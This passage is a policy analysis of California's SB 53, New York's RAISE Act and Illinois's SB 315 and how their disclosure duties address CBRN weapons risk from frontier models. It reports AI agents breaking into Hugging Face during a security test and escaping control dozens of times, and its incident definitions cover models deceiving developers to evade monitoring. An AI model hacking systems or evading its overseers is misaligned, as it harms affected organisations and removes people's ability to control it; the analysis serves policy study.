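Grouping the weapons as "CBRN" is practical because the same refusal training, filters and monitoring can protect against all four, and a lawmaker who lists them together doesn't have to predict which will matter next. It can also keep developers from overlooking a weapon that gets little attention. Gupta and colleagues found the radiological problem only because they tested for it. A biology-only trial of the same model would have found no material uplift.

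But the term can also lead readers to mistake evidence about one type of weapon for evidence about the others. The California expert report described growing evidence of "CBRN" risks from novices, but the OpenAI warning it cited was about biological threats. A reader could easily conclude that AI had become better at helping people build nuclear bombs. Gupta and colleagues conclude from their uneven results that developers must evaluate each weapon type separately.

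Even "biological" is too broad a category for some purposes. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses the governance of general-purpose models separately from that of biological AI tools. This makes sense, because a chatbot's refusal to advise a novice does not prevent anyone from running a genome model on their own computer.

The term "CBRN" is therefore useful for listing what a developer must consider, but misleading when used to describe test results. A developer that reports "no significant CBRN uplift" should say which of the four types of weapon it tested for. For nuclear weapons, it may be able to publish only that a government agency tested the model, and readers will have to decide how much reassurance that provides without seeing the result.

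## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The three state laws list the four types of weapon together, in identical words. They share most of their other definitions and duties because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. The laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report an incident, whether they protect employees who report concerns, and whether an outsider must check the developer's compliance.

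### How three bills converged

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

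The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was stricter than the amended one. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 but negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one close to California's and dropped the prohibition, so descriptions of the Act from 2025 are a poor guide to what developers must do. The amendment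 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to make developers hire independent auditors. It requires annual audits and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, both of which were in California's vetoed SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

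Lawyers disagree about how much the differences matter. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in all three states. A company can probably satisfy all three laws with one safety framework and one transparency report, but it will still have to track three sets of deadlines and filings.

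### Who must comply, and what counts as a catastrophic risk

All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later training by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

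The central term is catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

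A weapons risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets both parts of the definition, the scale of harm and the model's assistance. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the two parts as alternatives, which would make any expert-level help with a chemical weapon a catastrophic risk, however small the likely attack. Under the statutes, help with a poison that could harm only ten people isn't a catastrophic risk. A dirty bomb that killed no one could still qualify if it contaminated enough valuable property.

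None of the laws defines "expert-level assistance". The phrase describes the quality of the model's help, not how much the user gains from it. Help can therefore be expert-level without giving material uplift, as with the chemical plans in Gupta and colleagues' trial.

The statutes set a baseline of a kind by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that turns scattered public facts into a coherent plan, and a developer that wanted to report less could argue that it does.

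### What developers must publish

A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, the document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten subjects that it must address. The most relevant to weapons are:

- the capability thresholds the developer uses and how it tests for them
- the safeguards it applies on the basis of those tests
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
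- its use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased model weights

The rest include incident response, internal governance and the use of recognised standards.

The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards. California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording gives officials a better basis for rejecting a vague document, but none of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection.

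The laws also require the developer to comply with its framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now legally binding. If a company writes that it will put real-time filters on any model above its biological threshold, and then releases such a model without them, it has broken the law.

But the company can change the promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If a change like Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold counted as material, the company would have to explain it publicly but would not need anyone's approval.

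The other public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must report only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developers took under their frameworks. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

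Illinois's start date for transparency reports is uncertain. The safety framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, but the clause on these reports has no date of its own, so on a plain reading it begins with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. A developer could argue for 2028, because the report must summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois won't require until then. The difference will matter little, because large developers will have to publish much the same report for California and New York in 2027.

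Developers may redact either document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### What developers must tell the state

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to outsiders for use. Letting staff use the model or giving it to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as a release. A company could therefore work with a dangerous model for months without publishing anything about it.

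To cover this period, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. New York officials have already set quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

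New York's statute requires a developer to send only a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, and only for risks that arise from internal use. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* overstates this requirement by describing the filings as quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks.

Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

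- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

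Only the fourth can occur without actual harm.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

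The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office called DIGIT within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The public can't obtain these incident reports or the summaries of internal risk through freedom-of-information requests. It will see only annual state reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 for California, 2028 for New York and 2029 for Illinois.

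California's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows the state to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the forwarding clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York allows its office to forward both, so the office could alert another agency to a risk inside a company before anyone was harmed.

### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

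A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. These bans are broader than the publication duties because they apply to any statement, including a blog post or an interview. But a statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly misjudged a model's abilities based on sensible tests would have a defence.

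Outsiders may have trouble telling whether such a statement is false, so reports from employees are important. California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

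This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group in California. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. A software engineer outside the safety team could rely on it to report that the company had broken its own framework. The engineer would have a weaker claim after reporting a dangerous but lawful release, which is a real possibility when developers write their own rules.

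California makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Illinois Act doesn't include this rule. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other laws.

Only each state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clauses name only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

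New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. New York's registration portal is open, and in November 2026 the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

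| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | By release | By release | By release, with machine-readable risk summaries; start date unclear |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise |
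| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting or publication duties, so the state's requirements may grow without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but the legislature has to adopt them.

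### A model that crosses its developer's biological threshold

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states. On 1 March 2027, its tests show that a new model, due for release on 1 April, has crossed the company's own threshold for help with known biological weapons. In its framework, the company has promised to use real-time filters on any model that crosses this threshold.

The finding does not trigger a reporting deadline in any of the three states. It isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived the developer. The company therefore has no duty to notify the authorities on 1 March, unless it has promised to in its own framework.

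A developer must follow its framework. In California and New York, this means reviewing the test results and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and adding the filters it promised. Illinois won't enforce its own requirement to have and follow a framework until 2028.

If staff are already using the model, the company may have assessed the risks of that use, such as misuse by an employee. The company sends a summary of that assessment to all three states with its next quarterly filing. But the 1 March finding concerns what outside customers could do with the model, so the company could reasonably leave it out of a summary about internal use. The states might therefore not learn of the finding before the release.

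The company must publish its transparency report by 1 April. California and New York require the report to include summaries of the biological risk assessment and its results, the role of outside evaluators, and the safeguards the company added under the framework. Illinois, on a plain reading of its law, also requires those summaries to be machine-readable. The company doesn't have to send the report to any of the three states, so officials can read it on the company's website when everyone else does.

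The company could redact test questions that would help an attacker, on grounds of public safety, and details of its filters, on grounds of cybersecurity. It would have to give its reasons and keep the full version until 2032. But it may not need to redact much, because the law requires only summaries, and a company doesn't have to explain what it leaves out of a summary. Leaving out the fact that the model crossed the threshold would be much riskier, since a report that described the tests without their main result could count as materially misleading.

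The company might instead decide that its threshold was too low and raise it on 20 March so that the model no longer crosses it. The laws allow this, and the company wouldn't have to publish its justification until 19 April, more than two weeks after the release. It still couldn't suggest in its transparency report that it had judged the model by the old threshold.

Suppose instead that the company leaves the threshold unchanged, releases the model without the promised filters and writes that it followed its framework. The Attorneys General of California and New York could each sue over the broken promise and the false statement. If courts treated these as two separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. From 2028 Illinois could add $4 million, for a total of $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as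 a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading companies.

A safety team employee who foresaw this could report it before the release. California and Illinois would protect that person from retaliation. A report might be the only way for a state to learn about the missing filters in time to ask the company about them.

If someone later uses the model in an attack that seriously injures 60 people, the incident duties apply. If the developer learns the facts at 9 a.m. on 10 May, it must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 13 May and to California by 25 May. If more people are in imminent danger, it must tell an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 11 May. Officials could share the report with other agencies and the federal government.

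If the same release happened a year later, the legal requirements would differ mainly in Illinois. The company would have to follow its framework under Illinois law too, and hire an auditor to check its compliance that year. The auditor could see the unredacted documents, and the company would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act doesn't require the audit to happen before any particular release, so the auditor might examine this one months afterwards.

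### Whether an official can stop the release

None of the three laws gives an official the power to approve, delay or block a model's release based on how dangerous the model is. In the example, the company could lawfully announce that its model had crossed the biological threshold and release it the same day, as long as its framework allowed the release and its statements were true.

The disclosure statement is the nearest thing to a licence. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and Illinois has the same rule. But the statement covers the company's identity and ownership, not the safety of its models, and neither statute gives grounds for refusing one. The penalty for operating without it is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A state spokesperson declined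 to explain how New York would enforce registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The remedy these laws provide is a fine after a company has broken its own framework. SB 53 mentions court orders only as a way to protect whistleblowers. An Attorney General who learned that a company was about to break its framework could threaten to sue, and the company might back down. All three laws leave existing legal remedies in place, so a state could also ask a court to halt a release under another law, if one applied.

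New York's original bill would have made it unlawful to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that prohibition, so the developer decides whether to release a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, where it said that the law aims to increase transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

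## The argument that disclosure lowers the risk

Since no official can use these laws to stop a dangerous release, most of the protection they offer has to come from developers acting differently because they must publish. For that to reduce the danger from CBRN weapons, five things have to be true:

1. The laws cover the developers whose models could give dangerous help.
2. Those developers assess the risk competently.
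3. They disclose their findings accurately, and outsiders can tell whether they have.
4. Disclosure has consequences for a developer that manages the risk badly.
5. Those consequences reduce the dangerous help that people get from AI.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts about each add up. If each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is only about a third. A premise can be partly true, and a law that improves safeguards at two companies out of five still does some good. But an accurate report that nobody acts on doesn't make a model any less useful to an attacker.

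Even if the laws cover the right developers, and those developers assess the risk well and report it honestly, the reports may not lead to any action, or the action may not make weapons harder to build.

### What supporters expect

The motto "trust but verify" comes from the California expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls the problem behind the motto an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins made much the same case in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), soon after Newsom signed the bill.

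If developers' reports revealed that biological safeguards often fail, legislators could require better ones, even if the developers themselves felt no pressure to improve them. This would work only if the legislature acted in time and the reports contained enough detail for legislators to know what to require.

Supporters also value the law's flexibility. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, a statute written in 2024 might have required developers to show that their models scored below experts on virology questions. By early 2025 that test no longer worked, and replacing it would have needed a new law, whereas SB 53 lets developers change their tests themselves.

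The same AEI analysis credits transparency laws with holding developers to their safety commitments. The think tank Brookings points out that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do. The law therefore adds most at companies that might otherwise have broken their promises. It also gives companies that would have kept theirs anyway some assurance that a rival can't gain an advantage by quietly ignoring its own framework.

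Brookings expects protected whistleblowers to provide early warnings from inside the companies. Such warnings could matter a lot for weapons risks, because safety staff see the detailed results that a published summary can leave out. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but nobody else can bring a private suit for a breach of the Act. But the protection covers few employees, as Winshell reported.

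The agreement between the California and Carnegie reports is weak evidence that the approach works, because their endorsements are less independent than they look. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the California report and co-wrote the Carnegie one, and he has since joined Anthropic. One of the Carnegie report's advisers now works at OpenAI, and another of its writers works at the California office that receives incident reports. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and the Carnegie writers themselves say that more should follow SB 53.

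SB 53 also put more of the "trust" than the "verify" into law. Its author, Senator Wiener, left out the third-party audits that were in SB 1047, but predicted in February 2026 that they might return (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The California report had warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of the dangers of smoking despite the available evidence.

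### No duty to reduce the risk

SB 53 imposes no general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, although Brookings describes its catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care, which would normally mean such an obligation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use does not have to reduce that risk at all. ARI adds that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant.

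Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a point ARI accepts. OpenAI, for example, promises in its framework to have sufficient safeguards before it releases any model that reaches High. If tests show that a model has reached High, the law therefore requires OpenAI to reduce the risk. This answers much of the objection when a developer's framework is demanding.

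A disclosure law does much less to lower the risk when a developer's commitments are vague. Suppose two companies find that their new models can help novices with known biological weapons. One has promised to add real-time filters at that threshold, and the other has promised to "consider appropriate measures". The law requires the first company to add filters, but the second can consider them, decide against them and release its model legally. The law therefore puts the most pressure on the companies that promise the most, which gives them a reason to promise less.

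ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act because it required safeguards and prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk. New York dropped the prohibition before the law took effect, so that comparison is out of date. None of the three states now requires a developer to bring the risk below a level set by someone other than the developer.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

A binding promise helps only if the company leaves it in its framework even when it would prefer to break it. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

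Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. The new version replaces a commitment to stop with commitments to disclose, and relies more on published plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

The argument has some merit, because a person who can't get dangerous help from one model can try another. But it is a stronger argument against one company pausing alone than against filters, because a company that pauses could lose its place in the industry, while one that uses filters loses some customers and blocks some legitimate research. Anthropic's revision removed a promise about the future but left the company's filters for known biological weapons in place.

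If every developer would accept a pause but none will pause alone, they need a rule that binds all of them. A disclosure law can't solve this problem, because it binds each company only to its own promises.

SB 53 would not have prevented the change. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Act's requirements, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as part of a framework. A company can keep its most ambitious commitments out of the document that binds it, although it must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document. Even if the pledge had been in the statutory framework, Anthropic could have removed it as long as it published a justification.

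Forbidding companies to weaken their frameworks could backfire, because their lawyers would then advise them to promise very little. A minimum set by the state would avoid this problem, since companies could still weaken their promises, but not below that level. In November 2026, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended such a minimum, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A minimum would reduce the flexibility that supporters value in SB 53.

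### The first year of SB 53

The first public allegation of a breach came about six weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, described the case as a possible first test of the law. The case concerned cybersecurity, but the same legal duty would apply to a promise about biological safeguards.

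OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), the company argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that its tests had not found in this one. OpenAI also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that OpenAI had neither followed the framework nor updated it before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no SB 53 action over the model appears to have followed.

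The episode supports both sides of the argument. Within days of a release, outsiders noticed an apparent gap between a company's framework and its conduct, and the company had to defend itself against a claim that it had broken the law. Before 2026, the complaint would have been about a voluntary policy. But the defence suggests that a company may not need to rewrite an inconvenient promise if it worded the promise loosely enough.

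California's first lawsuit over frontier AI safety came nine months later, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July security test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI under two older and broader laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

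The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models. It wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that no court has yet ruled on the claims, and that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation, a different penalty from SB 53's.

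This is the best evidence so far that what a company says about safety can have legal consequences. It is weaker evidence for SB 53, because Bonta could have brought both claims without the Act. The Act may still make such suits easier by requiring developers to put more of their practices in writing, so that prosecutors can compare them with what the developers did.

The suit also shows that a company's disclosures can be used against it. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", although the other cases were not separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company that kept worse records would have had less to disclose. If the prospect of consequences leads developers to keep worse records of biological tests, everyone could end up knowing less about the risk.

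OpenAI changed its behaviour after the attack. It says it strengthened safeguards across its research systems, reviewed its models' activity and notified the organisations affected. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, in September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards disclosure even when unsure whether an incident was significant. OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

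SB 53 probably had little to do with the changes, which followed a serious public failure. OpenAI made several of them while facing investigations and widespread criticism. Reuters also found that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Disclosure adds little to what the public knows when others have already found the problem.

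Supporters can point to a quicker effect on policy than on the companies. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state published recommendations for stronger rules, which legislators would still have to pass. The recommendations include a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

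This is roughly the process the Carnegie writers had in mind, except that most of the evidence came from cyberattacks that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. The attacks have also shaped the proposals, which mainly concern models that escape control. A rule written for that problem won't necessarily stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

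### What a fine costs a developer

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a developer left out a promised filter and then lied about it, all three states together could seek at most $10 million, or about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

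Keeping a promise can cost much more than the fine for breaking it. At the same rate, Anthropic takes in $1.25 billion a week. If it delayed a release by a week to finish a safeguard and lost only 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose $12.5 million, more than 12 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A company thinking only about money would also discount the fine by the chance of not being caught. The total fine could be higher if a court treated each day or each statement as a separate violation, but no court appears to have decided how to count violations under SB 53.

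The fine therefore matters mainly because of the other consequences of a violation. Employees may leave a company that has broken its safety promises, and government customers may go elsewhere. A finding that the company broke the law could also help people who sue it over actual harm. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks so little. Companies do seem to care about being found in violation, judging by how firmly OpenAI denied the allegation, but it is less clear whether they care enough to delay a valuable model.

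### What publication has done elsewhere

Other industries have had to publish unflattering information for decades. The best-known American case is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, but the program doesn't require them to release less. Over the following decade or so, reported releases of the chemicals tracked from the start fell by nearly half.

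Investors seem to have been one reason. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

The total fall in reported releases overstates what publication achieved, because Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990 and factories measured or estimated their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared the factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. The large reductions that factories reported for lead and nitric acid did not match those readings.

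Restaurant hygiene grades have a similar history. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display them in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found higher inspection scores and fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) concluded that the apparent health benefit came from an earlier salmonella outbreak, which had made the years before grading look unusually bad. Restaurants may well have improved their scores without making customers safer.

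Publication can even make things worse. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, doctors responded by operating on healthier patients. The doctors' figures improved, while sicker patients did worse. An AI developer could similarly choose an easier test or raise a threshold, which would make its transparency report look better without changing the model.

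These cases suggest that publishing figures changes conduct when the figures are comparable and someone who sees them has a reason to act. Frontier AI developers' disclosures are currently hard to compare. Factories report pounds of a named chemical, so a journalist can rank them. AI developers choose their own thresholds and tests, and the three state laws do not give them a common measure. A reader therefore can't tell from two companies' transparency reports whose model is more likely to help a novice make a biological weapon.

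Customers also have less reason to act. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself, but a programmer who stops using a model with weak biological safeguards is no safer, because an attack would endanger users and non-users. Some customers would prefer weaker safeguards, especially biologists whose harmless questions keep getting blocked. The Toxics Release Inventory is a more hopeful comparison, since pollution also harms people who never buy the product. As with pollution, the pressure on AI companies would have to come from investors, staff, journalists and governments.

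Investors in polluting companies could at least foresee clean-up costs and new regulations. If an AI company helped someone cause a pandemic, the damage might be enormous, but the chance of that in any one year is small. No company could pay for more than a fraction of the damage, so its share price will reflect only the part it expects to pay.

### From consequences to less dangerous help

Even if disclosure puts a developer under pressure, it lowers the risk only if the developer responds by making dangerous help harder to get. Some evidence suggests that published promises can have this effect. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its own policy called for them, and its filters later limited one virus researcher to its weakest models. But Anthropic made the Opus 4 decision in May 2025, before SB 53 existed, under a policy it had adopted voluntarily. The decision therefore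 doesn't show how much legal enforcement adds, or what a less willing company would do.

SB 53's first year appears to have produced no similar example. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex and the lawsuit over Hugging Face both concerned cybersecurity. In the best-documented recent change to biological safeguards, Anthropic loosened its public model's filters to reduce false alarms. That may have been the right decision, but the law did not require Anthropic to show an official first that the new filters caught as many dangerous requests as the old ones.

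How much disclosure lowers the risk also depends on where blocked users go next. In one of the five cases Anthropic published, a service sent some sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. Suppose pressure from disclosure leads the largest developers to block 60 of every 100 people who would otherwise get dangerous help from their models. If half of those 60 get equally good help elsewhere, only 30 of the 100 are left without it.

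Suppose also that each person's chance of making a weapon is 2% without AI and 5% with it. Before the new safeguards, all 100 people had a 5% chance. Afterwards, the 70 who still get help have a 5% chance and the other 30 have a 2% chance, for an average of 4.1%. That reduction would be worthwhile for a law that costs developers little, but it is less than a third of the three percentage points that AI added. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial can fairly be read as showing that models add less to a novice's chances than this example assumes. If so, even perfect safeguards would reduce the risk by less.

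## Which models, developers and events the laws leave out

Pressure on the large developers doesn't affect models, companies or events that the laws don't cover. California's legislators set many of these limits deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to meet opponents' objections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the compute threshold, exempted publicly available information, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. New York and Illinois then adopted the resulting limits.

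### Models below the compute threshold

A frontier model must be a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The California Legislature defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

A genome model such as Evo probably fails on both counts. Users can adapt it to many tasks, but it outputs genetic sequences, which are hard to call general. Training it also takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so a model that went once through Evo's nine trillion DNA letters would need almost two trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

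Lowering the threshold would not be enough to cover these models, because they would still have to count as general-purpose. They would need their own category, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order. That order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of its threshold for other models. A model trained on the same nine trillion letters would pass that threshold with about two billion parameters.

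A rule covering all high-performing biological tools would largely burden academic and other small laboratories whose tools are harmless. If 23% of these tools have potential for misuse, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, the rule would cover more than three harmless tools for every worrying one. Legislators could limit it to models trained on viruses that infect people, but even that would cover Protein Set Transformer, whose developers judged its risk to be low.

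Frontier developers may have to consider these tools anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that testing each alone would miss. The statutes exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If an AI agent could run a design tool for a novice who couldn't use it unaided, the agent's developer would find it hard to justify leaving that risk out of its assessment, although the tool's maker would have no duties under these laws.

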